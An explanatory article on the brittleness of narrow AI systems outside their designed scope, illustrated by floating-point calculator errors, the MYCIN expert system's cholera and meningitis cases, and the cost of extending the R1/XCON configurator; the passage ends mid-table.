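# Brittleness of narrow AI systems outside their designed scope

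## What scope, breadth, depth and brittleness mean

In artificial intelligence, brittleness is a sharp loss of competence just outside the range of problems a system's makers had in mind, usually with no sign from the system that it has left that range. Computer scientists used the word in the 1980s for a failing of expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement in one field. The questions of how far a machine's competence extends and what happens beyond that limit apply to almost any system people rely on, whether a pocket calculator, a medical adviser or a large language model such as ChatGPT.

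Suppose someone at the bedside of a patient with cholera consults three machines. Cholera is a diarrhoeal disease that can kill within hours without treatment. According to the World Health Organization's *Cholera* (2026), a severe case needs intravenous fluid, oral rehydration solution and antibiotics. In a treatment guide for the 2010 outbreak in Haiti, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the prompt replacement of lost fluids and salts ahead of everything else.

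A calculator accepts digits and arithmetic signs. The CDC guide sets 100 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram for a severely dehydrated patient, so for a 60-kilogram patient the user enters 60 × 100 and gets 6000. The user has to keep track of the disease, the unit and the rule, because none of them is entered. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system from Stanford that advised physicians on bacterial infections, accepted single words and standard phrases, which the physician typed in reply to its questions about organisms, symptoms, sites of infection and laboratory results. A language model accepts a description of the whole case in the user's own words. The most recent models also accept images, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*.

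### Three kinds of system

A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote by hand. MYCIN's instructions were production rules, each with a pattern and an action. A simplified rule might be "if the organism is of this type and the site is the blood, consider that drug." The program compares the pattern with the facts in its database. If they match, it carries out the action; otherwise, it tries another rule. Rules like this produce the whole consultation, including the program's questions.

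A trained model learns from examples instead of following rules written by its developers. The developers collect examples with the right answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those labels. A churn model, for instance, learns from past customers' records to estimate which current customers are about to leave. Unless someone has added a check, a trained model will generally return an output for any input in the right format, even one quite unlike the examples.

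Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a system that processes ordinary language and generates text in response to a user's prompt. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, it differs from earlier medical classifiers because nobody has to prepare special inputs for each task, and users can adapt it with a prompt or outside documents instead of retraining it.

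### Scope, breadth and depth

The *designed scope* of a system is the set of tasks, inputs and conditions that its makers built it, or trained and tested it, to handle. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) gave MYCIN's task as choosing antibiotics for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), and the program later covered meningitis too. Cholera falls slightly outside this scope. It is a bacterial infection, and antibiotics are part of the treatment for severe cases, but the bacteria are in the gut.

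A system's scope includes its conditions of use as well as its subject. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had some and understood the program's limits. He told a questioner at his lecture that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. A clinic that gave the same program to an untrained volunteer would be using it outside its designed scope, even if the code were unchanged.

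*Breadth* is how many different kinds of task a system can do at a stated level. A calculator does a handful of arithmetical operations, while a language model can draft a letter, translate it and write a short program. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define breadth in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold of performance, so the range shrinks when the threshold goes up. In September 2023 they judged that the leading language models matched at least the median skilled adult on short essays and simple coding. On most other tasks, including mathematics, they put the models only at or somewhat above the level of an unskilled person. Those models are three years old, but breadth still depends on the threshold, which is one reason people still disagree over whether a language model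 counts as narrow.

*Depth* is how hard a problem of one kind can be before the system stops solving it reliably. Morris and colleagues measure it as performance on a task relative to adults who have the skill. MYCIN was deep in this sense. On the kind of case it was designed for, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial diseases who worked in the same way. Language models can also be deep in places. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested seven models and 22 gastroenterologists on 67 difficult cases with gut symptoms. The suggestions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, covered 76.1% of the diagnoses that the study counted as instructive, against 45.5% for the specialists, who could use search engines and other ordinary resources. These were written cases,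 in which somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record, so the result shows depth in reading case reports rather than in medicine as a whole.

A *distribution* is how often each kind of input, with its right answer, occurs in a given setting. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use. In some countries, years pass between cholera outbreaks. In a quiet year, nearly every patient who reaches a clinic there with watery diarrhoea has something else, but in an outbreak a large share have cholera. A model trained on the quiet years would face a distribution shift in an outbreak, because the same symptom would be much more likely to mean cholera. A shift can also occur without any change in the patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates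 changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. If a hospital's records began to give weights in pounds under a heading labelled kilograms, the distribution of the inputs would change even if the patients stayed the same.

A *silent failure* is a wrong answer that has the same form as a right one and comes with no error message or warning. For example, MYCIN responded to a cholera case by recommending two weeks of an antibiotic and did not mention fluids. Errors in trained models can go unnoticed for a long time because the labels that would expose them often arrive late or never, as Leest and colleagues point out. The term is now also used for chains of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. In every case in the preprint *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the failing part still had the status "operational", and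 a bad result later in the chain or an outside audit revealed the failure.

### McCarthy's definition of brittleness

McCarthy (1984) argued in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that expert systems were brittle because hardly any had the common sense that practically every human being has, although they performed impressively in their specialities. He used "brittle" to mean that they were "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and that they usually did not recognise their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted this definition in *CYC*, but also described a brittle program more loosely as one that breaks down on problems its builders did not foresee.

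The two faults McCarthy identified affect different people. A system that is hard to extend makes more work for its maintainers, who at least know about the problem, while a system that gives no sign of its limits is a danger to its users.

McCarthy thought expert systems were hard to extend because of how they stored facts. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one. A production rule, he observed, holds a fact only as part of a specific procedure, so a new use generally requires a new rule. He called the existing methods of changing programs "education by brain surgery". According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, however, MYCIN's designers wanted a simple, uniform format because it would be easy to modify. The two views are compatible, because adding a rule about a familiar kind of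 bacterium is much easier than adding a new kind of thing to reason about, such as a patient's death. Some writers now include the difficulty of adapting a system in what they mean by narrow AI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure, at least slightly, after even a small change of context.

A system can have either fault without the other. A user cannot add a new function to an ordinary calculator from its keypad, but the calculator shows an error if the user divides by zero. MYCIN handled bacteria missing from its database in much the same way. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so someone would have had to add the organism by hand. But when given an unfamiliar bacterium, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". This didn't help with treatment, though it let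 the physician know to look elsewhere. MYCIN did not flag all its limits, as its cholera answer shows, so whether a system signals its limits has to be judged case by case.

Language models come closer to the opposite combination. Extending one to a new task may take only a paragraph of instructions or an attached guideline, but it is harder to tell when the model has reached its limits. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical questions from which the correct answer was unavailable, with "insufficient information" as an option. The best scorer, GPT-4o, chose that option in 38.2% of cases, and the openly downloadable models did so much less often. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, but progress alone may not fix the problem. In its review of earlier work, *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models of various sizes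 and families are poor at *abstention* (declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, instead of guessing), and that additional training for reasoning made them worse at it.

Language models can still hold back from answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence exceeded a set threshold. With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of the same instruction, 13 led to abstention on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine whether a model abstains at all. However, a 100% threshold is a poor test of whether a model abstains on the right questions, because any doubt is then reason enough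 to decline.

### The plateau and the fall

McCarthy's definition doesn't cover how quickly competence drops. The usual image for this comes from Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). In it, height represents a system's competence, and horizontal distance represents how far a problem lies from the ones its builders had in mind. An expert system, they wrote, works on a high plateau until it reaches the end of its knowledge, then falls steeply to complete incompetence. People fall too, but their plateau is much broader and their fall gentler.

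Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to match a typical practitioner with 50 to 1,000 if/then rules. It is harder to reproduce the way human competence declines gradually outside a specialty, since on their account this depends on many layers of weaker, more general knowledge beneath the expertise. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can draw on general electronics, experience with the manufacturer's other products or a handbook, and if all that fails, can turn the circuit off and on again or hit it. Lenat and Feigenbaum also imagined a factory where someone has accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still take a large part, but that a small one might fall through the hole. A typical scheduling program describes the machine at only one level and has no way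 to infer what the hole changes.

These cases are plausible but imagined, so they don't measure how steeply competence falls. Lenat and Feigenbaum called their proposed remedy, general knowledge plus analogy, the Breadth Hypothesis because they had less hard evidence for it than for their claims about specialist knowledge. They also held that researchers should settle such questions by running programs that can surprise them. The plateau and the fall are best treated as a claim to be tested, originally about hand-written expert systems. The competence of trained models and language models may decline differently at the edge of their scope.

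A fair test would give a system and a group of people the same problems, at increasing distances from the familiar ones, and compare how fast their scores drop. If the system's scores drop sharply while the people's drop slowly, that supports the claim that the system is brittle. If both drop at a similar rate, the distant problems may simply be harder. The testers also have to define "distant" before they see any results. Otherwise, they could count a problem as distant because the system failed it, which would make the sharp drop true by definition.

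Someone who must decide how far to trust a particular system can work through the judgement in this order:

1. Learn how systems of that kind fail, because a calculator, an expert system and a language model go wrong in different ways.
2. State the designed scope in writing, including who will use the system and under what conditions.
3. Measure breadth and depth within that scope.
4. Test the system on problems beyond the scope, beginning just past the edge.
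5. Interpret the scores: a drop may come from brittleness, from harder problems or from a defect in the test.
6. Restrict the system to the scope in which it has proved reliable, or widen its competence and measure again.

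## How a calculator fails

A calculator's makers can specify its designed scope as a range of numbers and a count of digits. It can still give wrong answers to problems that most users would think are well within that scope, because of how it stores numbers.

### Floating-point numbers

Most calculators use floating-point numbers, which have the form m × bᵉ, where m has a fixed number of digits, b is the base, and the exponent e sets the position of the point. Google's *Arithmetic in the Android M Calculator*, a design note for the company's phone calculator, gives the example of 1/300, which a calculator might store as 0.333333333333 × 10⁻², dropping every 3 after the twelfth. The HP-15C, a programmable scientific calculator of the 1980s, keeps ten decimal digits and a two-digit exponent. Phone and computer software mostly uses double precision, which has base 2 and 53 binary digits, or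 about 16 decimal digits.

The fixed size makes the arithmetic fast. A modern processor core can often do billions of these calculations per second, as Boehm (2020) notes in *Towards an API for the Real Numbers*. The arithmetic is also accurate enough for nearly everything people measure. A clinic measures a patient's weight to two or three digits, so an error in the tenth digit of a dose makes no difference.

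A calculator rounds any result that has more digits than its number format can hold. The rounding error is serious only if a later step magnifies it.

### Three failures, digit by digit

Take the square root of 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. The terms cancel, so the answer is √0, which is 0. In double precision the calculation goes like this:

1. 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ is 1.0000000000000001, which needs 17 digits. The nearest number the format can hold is 1.
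2. 1 − 1 gives 0, where exact arithmetic would give 10⁻¹⁶.
3. 0 − 10⁻¹⁶ gives −10⁻¹⁶, which the format can hold without trouble.
4. A negative number has no real square root, so the display shows an error message.

Step 2 is a case of cancellation, the subtraction of two nearly equal numbers. The leading digits cancel, and much of what remains may be rounding error from earlier steps. *Lies My Calculator and Computer Told Me* (Stewart, 2008) subtracts 10,681√2 from 8721√3. To ten digits these are 15105.21506 and 15105.21509, so the calculated difference is 0.00003, which has only one significant digit. The difference also equals 1 ÷ (8721√3 + 10,681√2), and in that form the calculator gives 0.00003310115, correct to seven digits. The choice between two equivalent formulas can therefore determine whether a problem is too hard for a calculator.

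A calculator can also fail without subtracting. In its HP-15C handbook, HP asks the reader to enter 10, take the square root 50 times, then square the result 50 times. The squaring should undo the roots and return 10, but the calculator returns 1.

Each square root roughly halves the number's distance from 1. Starting from 10, the first three results are 3.162277660, 1.778279410 and 1.333521432. The exact result after 50 roots is about 1.000000000000002, but the calculator keeps only ten digits, so it has stored 1.000000000 since a little after the thirtieth root. Squaring 1 any number of times gives 1. Exact arithmetic would keep the tiny excess over 1, and 50 squarings would then raise the result to the power 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵), which gives 10.

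Any starting number above 1 also ends up as 1. Repeated square roots raise a number between 0 and 1 no further than 0.9999999999, and 50 squarings then bring it so close to zero that the calculator stores 0. HP points out that each of the hundred operations is as accurate as ten digits allow, and that a single rounding error would be enough to produce the same result.

The last example comes from the calculus classroom. The derivative of a function is its rate of change, and a student can estimate it by moving a small distance h and dividing the change in the function by h. For eˣ at x = 1 the true answer is e, or 2.718281828. On a ten-digit calculator the estimate (e¹⁺ʰ − e) ÷ h comes out as follows:

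| h | e¹⁺ʰ as stored | After subtracting 2.718281828 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.721001470 | 0.002719642 | 2.719642 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.718309011 | 0.000027183 | 2.7183 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.718282100 | 0.000000272 | 2.72 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.718281831 | 0.000000003 | 3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.718281828 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking h improves the estimate in theory, but here it does so only down to about 10⁻⁵, after which cancellation removes more digits than the smaller step gains. With h = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the two exponentials agree for about a thousand digits, so their computed difference is 0 and the estimate is too. That assumes the calculator can store 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The HP-15C would turn it into 0, and the user would be dividing 0 by 0. Stewart warns that with almost any continuous function, a student who keeps shrinking h will eventually get zero.

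Even a machine as simple as a calculator has no single pattern of decline. In the table, the estimate gets worse over several rows before it collapses, rather than falling suddenly from a plateau as Lenat and Feigenbaum described for expert systems. The repeated roots fit their description better. With 20 roots and 20 squarings, the HP-15C would still return something close to 10, but by 35 of each it would return 1.

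### What the user sees at the edge

Sometimes a calculator shows an error message or otherwise signals that it cannot give the answer, as an ordinary calculator does when the user divides by zero. If a result is too large for the HP-15C, it substitutes the largest number it can hold, 9.999999999 × 10⁹⁹, and the display blinks. Results closer to zero than 10⁻⁹⁹ become 0 without any warning.

A wrong number that appears without warning is more dangerous. In another of HP's examples, a consultant called Susan earns a penny a second for a year, paid into an account at 11.25% annual interest compounded every second. Her HP-15C gives a total of $376,877.67, but the bank's correct figure is $333,783.35. The interest rate per second is about 0.000000003567. When Susan adds 1, the calculator keeps ten digits and stores 1.000000004, which raises the rate by 12%. She then compounds that rate over 31,536,000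 seconds. Without the bank's figure, she would have no reason to doubt her total. HP shows how to get the correct total on the same calculator by computing the logarithm of 1 plus the rate in a way that keeps the lost digits.

A calculator's output does not reliably show whether a problem has an answer. The square root in the first example has an answer, but the user gets an error. The expression 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3) has no answer because it divides by zero, but Popovitch reports in *The Impossible Calculator* that the programming language Python returns 18,014,398,509,481,984. None of the three decimals has an exact binary form, so Python calculates a divisor slightly greater than zero, which does not trigger its division-by-zero error.

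Checking with a second calculator catches some of these errors. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, describes a test calculation whose true answer is exactly 9, on which different machines gave results from 0 to about 71.25. But agreement is weak evidence if the machines use the same arithmetic. According to Google, several online calculators give −0.00839670971 for sin(10¹⁵) + sin(10¹⁵ + π), which should be 0, because they follow the same floating-point standard.

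In *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?*, Kahan (2006) recommends that people who can program rerun a calculation with every step rounded up, then again with every step rounded down. If the results are far apart, the calculation is sensitive to rounding. Susan's sum would come to about $278,000 one way and $377,000 the other, a large enough gap to warn her. Kahan says this test almost always exposes a sensitive piece of a program, although he thinks no such scheme is foolproof.

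The calculator can also correctly solve a different problem from the one the user intended. If a user enters 50 + 10%, the answer is 50.1 if 10% means the number 0.1, and 55 if it means a tenth of the 50, which is what someone adding a tip wants. Likewise, the sine of 30 is 0.5 if the 30 is in degrees and about −0.988 if it is in radians. Calculating more digits would not fix either mismatch.

### Computing as many digits as the answer needs

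Hans Boehm, a computer scientist at Google, set out to remove the rounding errors. *Small-data computing* (2017) describes the calculator supplied with Android 6.0, which works backwards from the display to find how precise each part of the calculation must be, rather than keeping a fixed number of digits at each step.

Suppose the user enters π + ⅓ and the display shows ten digits. The program computes π and ⅓ to 11 digits each, adds them and rounds to ten. Each input may be off by 1 in the eleventh digit, and the rounding may add up to 5 more. The total error is at most 7 in the eleventh digit, which is less than 1 in the tenth. Other operations need more care. Boehm explains that the program must compute the arctangent to about 100 digits to get even the first digit of tan(arctan(10¹⁰⁰)) right.

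Android's calculator represents a number as a procedure that can approximate it to any requested accuracy. Users can scroll along a result to see more digits, which the calculator computes as needed. Popovitch found in 2025 that an iPhone gave 0 for 10¹⁰⁰ + 1 − 10¹⁰⁰, while Android's calculator gave the correct answer, 1. Boehm reports that on a modern phone the calculator immediately shows 2.71828182845 for (1 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a value extremely close to e.

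The method is usually orders of magnitude slower than floating point. In Boehm's tests, checking a single division took about 3 microseconds and checking a tangent about 926. That is fast enough for someone pressing keys but far too slow for a program that does billions of operations. Popovitch concedes that the old errors appear only in contrived sums, not in taxes or tips. Susan's pennies are contrived too, but calculating interest on small, frequent payments is an ordinary task.

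### Why the exact calculator sometimes gives up

Boehm's program can compare two numbers by computing more and more digits of both. This eventually reveals any difference, but it can't prove that the numbers are equal, because a later digit might still differ.

Even a cleverer program cannot always tell whether a number equals 1. Boehm's proof starts with any computer program P and builds a number x in binary. The first digit after the point is 0 if P has stopped within one step and 1 if it is still running, the second digit does the same for two steps, and so on. Running P for n steps gives the nth digit. If P never stops, x is 0.1111…, which equals 1. If P does stop, x is less than 1. A general method for deciding whether x equals 1 would therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Mathematicians call such a question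 undecidable.

The Android calculator, as first released, had to find a nonzero digit in the divisor before it could work out how much precision a division needed. A user who entered 1 ÷ (π² ÷ π − π) was dividing by zero, since π² ÷ π equals π. The calculator computed the bracket to greater and greater precision, found only zeros, and continued until it reached a time limit. It then displayed a message that the calculation had been aborted. Entering 1 ÷ 0 gave an error at once, because the calculator also kept exact fractions wherever it could, and it could check directly whether a fraction was zero.

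Boehm's later version attaches labels to common irrational numbers, such as π, square roots and logarithms, and uses theorems about them to settle many comparisons. It can determine that π − π is zero, which an earlier version could not. It has no label for π², so it still cannot determine that π² − π² is zero.

Boehm acknowledges that the proof has a gap when applied to calculators, because nobody can type x on a keypad. An algorithm from 1994 can decide whether two numbers built from whole numbers with the usual scientific keys are equal, provided that Schanuel's conjecture, which is unproved, is true. Boehm knew of no working implementation and doubted that one would be practical. Some keypad expressions differ from 1 by so little that showing the difference would take more digits than there are atoms in the universe. The obstacle for someone using the calculator may therefore be time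 rather than logic, but the calculation times out either way.

In exchange, the user gets a timeout in some cases where floating point would have given a meaningless number. This is worthwhile for anyone relying on the answer, because they can act on a message that the calculation failed.

### What a proof can cover

Few systems have limits stated as precisely as a calculator's. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots of ordinary numbers, HP states a maximum error of half a unit in the tenth digit, within a stated range of sizes. HP calls its accuracy figures design goals rather than guarantees, but says that its designers believe they can prove they met these goals and that extensive testing had found no evidence to the contrary.

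For some functions the guarantee is weaker. The HP-15C gives the sine of 314,159,265,400,000 radians as 0.799, but the true value is −0.784. HP explains this with backward error analysis, in which a result is acceptable if it is nearly right for a slightly different input. This result meets that standard because the calculator uses a value of π correct to 13 digits, which has the same effect as changing the angle by about 7 parts in 10¹⁴. For an angle this large, that change is more than three full turns. The error doesn't matter to an engineer whose measurement is uncertain by more than that, but a mathematician who needs the sine of that exact number gets the wrong sign.

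These bounds apply to one keystroke at a time. A chain of accurate steps can still give a useless answer, as with the 50 roots, and Boehm notes that it may be quite difficult to find any reasonable error bound for a longer floating-point expression. His method extends the guarantee to the whole expression, so any number that appears is off by less than one in the last digit.

That guarantee covers only the expression the user entered. By 2020 the calculator had passed 500 million installations, and Boehm wrote that he no longer received bug reports about inaccurate results, apart from one or two bugs since fixed. Users still complained about "incorrect" answers, mostly because they had confused degrees with radians or expected the percent sign to work differently.

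The same error can occur when calculating the cholera patient's fluids. If the nurse enters the 60-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, the calculator multiplies 132 by 100 and shows 13,200 instead of 6000. The multiplication is correct, but nothing in the input marks the 132 as pounds, so a nurse or a language model using the calculator has to check the unit first.

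## How a rule-based expert system fails

Unlike the nurse's calculator, which had no prompt to check what the 132 meant, MYCIN prompts the physician for facts one at a time. Its developers chose both the questions and the answers it accepts. Its failures come mostly from those choices, and one consultation shows how.

### One consultation

According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN has two main parts: a knowledge base of rules and facts about infections, and an inference engine that applies them. The engine works backwards from a goal, a method programmers call backward chaining. To find out whether C is true, it looks for a rule that concludes C, such as "if B, then C". It then looks for a rule that concludes B, and so on until it reaches a fact that only the physician can supply.

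Every consultation starts from the same rule, which Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, calls the goal rule. In simplified form, it tells the program to find out whether any organism requires treatment, consider others that the laboratory has not yet grown, list the drugs that may work against them, and choose the best. The attempt to apply this rule produces the whole dialogue:

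1. The program needs to know whether an organism requires treatment. Another rule concludes that it does if the organism is associated with significant disease.
2. The program has no organism on record yet, so it asks whether the laboratory has grown any from the patient's samples.
3. If the answer is yes, five rules can help to decide whether the organism is significant. According to one of them, an organism from a normally sterile site, such as the blood, probably is.
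4. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so the program asks the physician.

MYCIN prompts the physician directly for laboratory results. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is only a contaminant, it first tries to infer the answer and prompts the physician if its rules are not enough. If the physician answers "unknown", the program skips any rule that depends on the answer and tries the others.

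Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives extracts from a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The laboratory had not identified the organism, so the physician entered "unknown" for its identity. The physician could still report that it was rod-shaped and Gram-negative, which is a result of a standard staining test. After dozens of questions, MYCIN listed four bacteria that might be responsible, including *E. coli*. It recommended one drug, gentamicin, to cover all four and used the patient's weight to calculate a dose of 119 milligrams every eight hours.

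### How the program adds up evidence

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attaches a certainty factor to each fact and each rule. The factor ranges from −1 (disproved) to 1 (established), and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out. The experts who supplied the rules chose each rule's factor by judging how much more strongly they would believe its conclusion if its conditions were true.

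One of Shortliffe's examples is a rule, with a factor of 0.8, that an organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria if it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (grows in oxygen). If the program holds these three facts with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, it takes the lowest, 0.6, as its certainty that all three are true. It then multiplies 0.6 by the rule's factor of 0.8 to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

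When two rules support the same conclusion, the program combines their certainty factors with this formula:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁)

For factors of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and full certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference, and further supporting rules bring the total closer to 1 without exceeding it.

MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors works best if each rule adds separate evidence. Ten rules with a factor of 0.4 produce a certainty of 0.994, even if all ten rely on the same finding in different words. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the MYCIN project's book, acknowledges that nothing in the program prevented this double counting. The rule writers had to look for overlaps and adjust the numbers by hand.

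MYCIN can also lose weak evidence, because it does not act on a certainty factor of 0.2 or less. Its makers introduced this cut-off to reduce the number of questions the user has to answer. If two rules each give streptococcus a factor of 0.1, the combined factor is 0.19, so the program drops streptococcus from the list of possible causes.

These faults did less damage than they might have because MYCIN prescribed for a group of likely organisms rather than just the most likely one. Its developers found that its advice did not depend on the exact values of the certainty factors, and that someone writing a rule could ignore the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

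### The test on ten meningitis cases

The best evidence of MYCIN's competence is a blinded comparison from 1979, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods selected ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case.

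MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth set of prescriptions. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

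The evaluators gave each prescriber 80 ratings and judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of them. The nine human prescribers scored between 30%, for the student, and 62.5%, for the highest-rated specialist. MYCIN's lead over that specialist was only two ratings, so the result is better evidence that the program matched the specialists than that it beat them. Five of the nine human prescribers failed at least once to cover a treatable organism, while MYCIN never did.

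The evaluators often disagreed with one another, so MYCIN's score of 65% may be better than it sounds. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four evaluators wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

The chosen cases did not test MYCIN at the limits of its scope. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so none showed what the program would do if the symptoms had another cause or the main infection was elsewhere in the body. Someone had also already examined the patients and summarised the findings. Yu and colleagues chose varied cases because ten consecutive admissions might have been too similar to test the program or the physicians fully. That was a sensible way to measure depth, but it can't show how often MYCIN would be right about a hospital's patients in an ordinary month.

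A later case shows one of these untested conditions. In an email to a colleague titled *what MYCIN says*, Shortliffe (1981) described running the program on an infant with suspected meningitis. MYCIN identified a virus as the most likely cause, recommended no antibiotic, and advised taking another sample of spinal fluid within 24 hours. The doctors at Stanford had started antibiotics, partly because they thought the child probably also had a urinary tract infection. Shortliffe explained that MYCIN "knows nothing about infections at other sites". Its advice may have been reasonable for the meningitis alone, since the intern, according to Shortliffe, thought waiting might have been acceptable without the other suspected infection.

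### A visible failure and a silent one

McCarthy explained MYCIN's limits by listing the kinds of things its rules could refer to, which he called its ontology. The list includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients appear only as a source of facts, and the program never compares one patient's infection with another's.

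When a physician enters a bacterium the program does not recognize, the program stops at that question. It has a list of expected answers for most questions, and the list for organisms contains 120 names. It compares the physician's answer with the list, then looks for a synonym in its dictionary, then tries to correct the spelling. If all this fails, it displays its "unrecognized response" message, suggests some acceptable answers and asks again.

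Cholera passes this check, so the physician sees no warning, only advice to give two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy thought the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended.

MYCIN gives this answer because its goal rule directs it to find the organisms that need treatment and the drugs that act on them, and tetracycline does act on cholera bacteria. No rule directs it to check what else is happening to the patient. The certainty factors also do not show whether an antibiotic is enough, because they measure confidence in the diagnosis. MYCIN assigns a certainty of 1 to any answer that the physician enters without a number, so a confirmed case of cholera begins with full certainty about the organism.

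MYCIN can also accept facts that contradict each other. McCarthy once entered amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, as the source of a sample from a male patient, and the program accepted this. Each answer is valid on its own, so the program can detect the contradiction only if someone has written a rule connecting the two. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently no rule that covered this sample.

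According to *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981), when too many facts were missing, MYCIN warned physicians that it could not reach a reliable conclusion. But this warning covered only facts the program checked for. It did not check for loss of fluid, so missing information about it could not trigger the warning.

MYCIN's developers could have fixed the cholera answer by adding a line about fluids, similar to the "Supportive therapy" note the program printed next to the virus in the infant's case. But this would correct the answer only for cholera. For the next disease that kills in a way the rules do not mention, the program would again recommend only an antibiotic.

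### Shallow rules and causal models

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, call MYCIN a shallow system because most of its chains of reasoning are short. It has no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. They call a system deep if it represents the principles and theories of its subject and can reason from them to a practical result. These terms describe the kind of knowledge a program contains, so a shallow system like MYCIN could still handle very difficult meningitis cases.

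Sophie, a research program that finds faults in physical devices, is an example of a deep system. It predicts how a device should behave for given inputs. If the actual output differs, the program uses the same knowledge to suggest which part may have broken. A shallow program would need a separate rule linking each symptom to a fault, and could not diagnose a symptom that its authors had left out.

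In a causal model of cholera, the bacteria damage the intestines, the damage makes the patient lose fluid, and the fluid loss kills the patient. A program with this model could compare how long the antibiotic takes to work with how long the patient has left. MYCIN's rules instead go straight from the organism to the drug. McCarthy (1984), in *Common Sense Knowledge*, points out that the program makes no prognosis and cannot answer a question such as "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?"

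McCarthy thought cholera would be difficult even for a program that could predict the effects of treatment, because the patient is losing fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. The systems he knew of represented an event by describing the new situation it led to. This was often enough, but it did not cover events that overlap in time.

Shallow rules can still give good advice because the experts did the causal reasoning beforehand. As McCarthy notes, the doctors who supplied MYCIN's knowledge had considered the treatments' effects. The program uses their conclusions without the reasons, which works as long as the new patient resembles the ones the doctors had in mind. If the patient differs in a way that would have changed the doctors' reasoning, the program cannot redo that reasoning.

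*Major Lessons from This Work* accepts that MYCIN was largely but not entirely shallow. It adds that the program used the same format for very different kinds of knowledge. "All *E. coli* are Gram-negative" is part of a definition, and "streptomycin can cause deafness" describes a cause. A rule could also record a chance pattern, such as a higher rate of *E. coli* infection among left-handed people at one hospital. The inference engine treated all three alike. Someone adapting the rules for another hospital would need to know which kind each one was, because a chance pattern, unlike a definition, probably would not hold there.

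Deep systems were not a practical alternative at the time. According to Bobrow and colleagues, these systems reasoned in such small steps that they were usually too slow for large real-world problems, and people used them only for research. A causal model is also limited because it can trace only the causes that someone has put into it.

### What it cost to extend R1

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, paid for years to keep extending R1, a rule-based program that checked customers' orders for VAX computers. It began work on R1 in 1978 with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University. A typical machine had about 90 components. R1 found missing or unsuitable parts, completed the order and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, partly because it was hard to change or add knowledge in conventional programs.

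The first prototype, which Digital tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules. By 1986 the program, by then called XCON, had about 3,500, and its development had taken more than 50 person-years. Bobrow and colleagues put the number of added rules at 2,500, slightly less than those totals imply, and break them down by purpose:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
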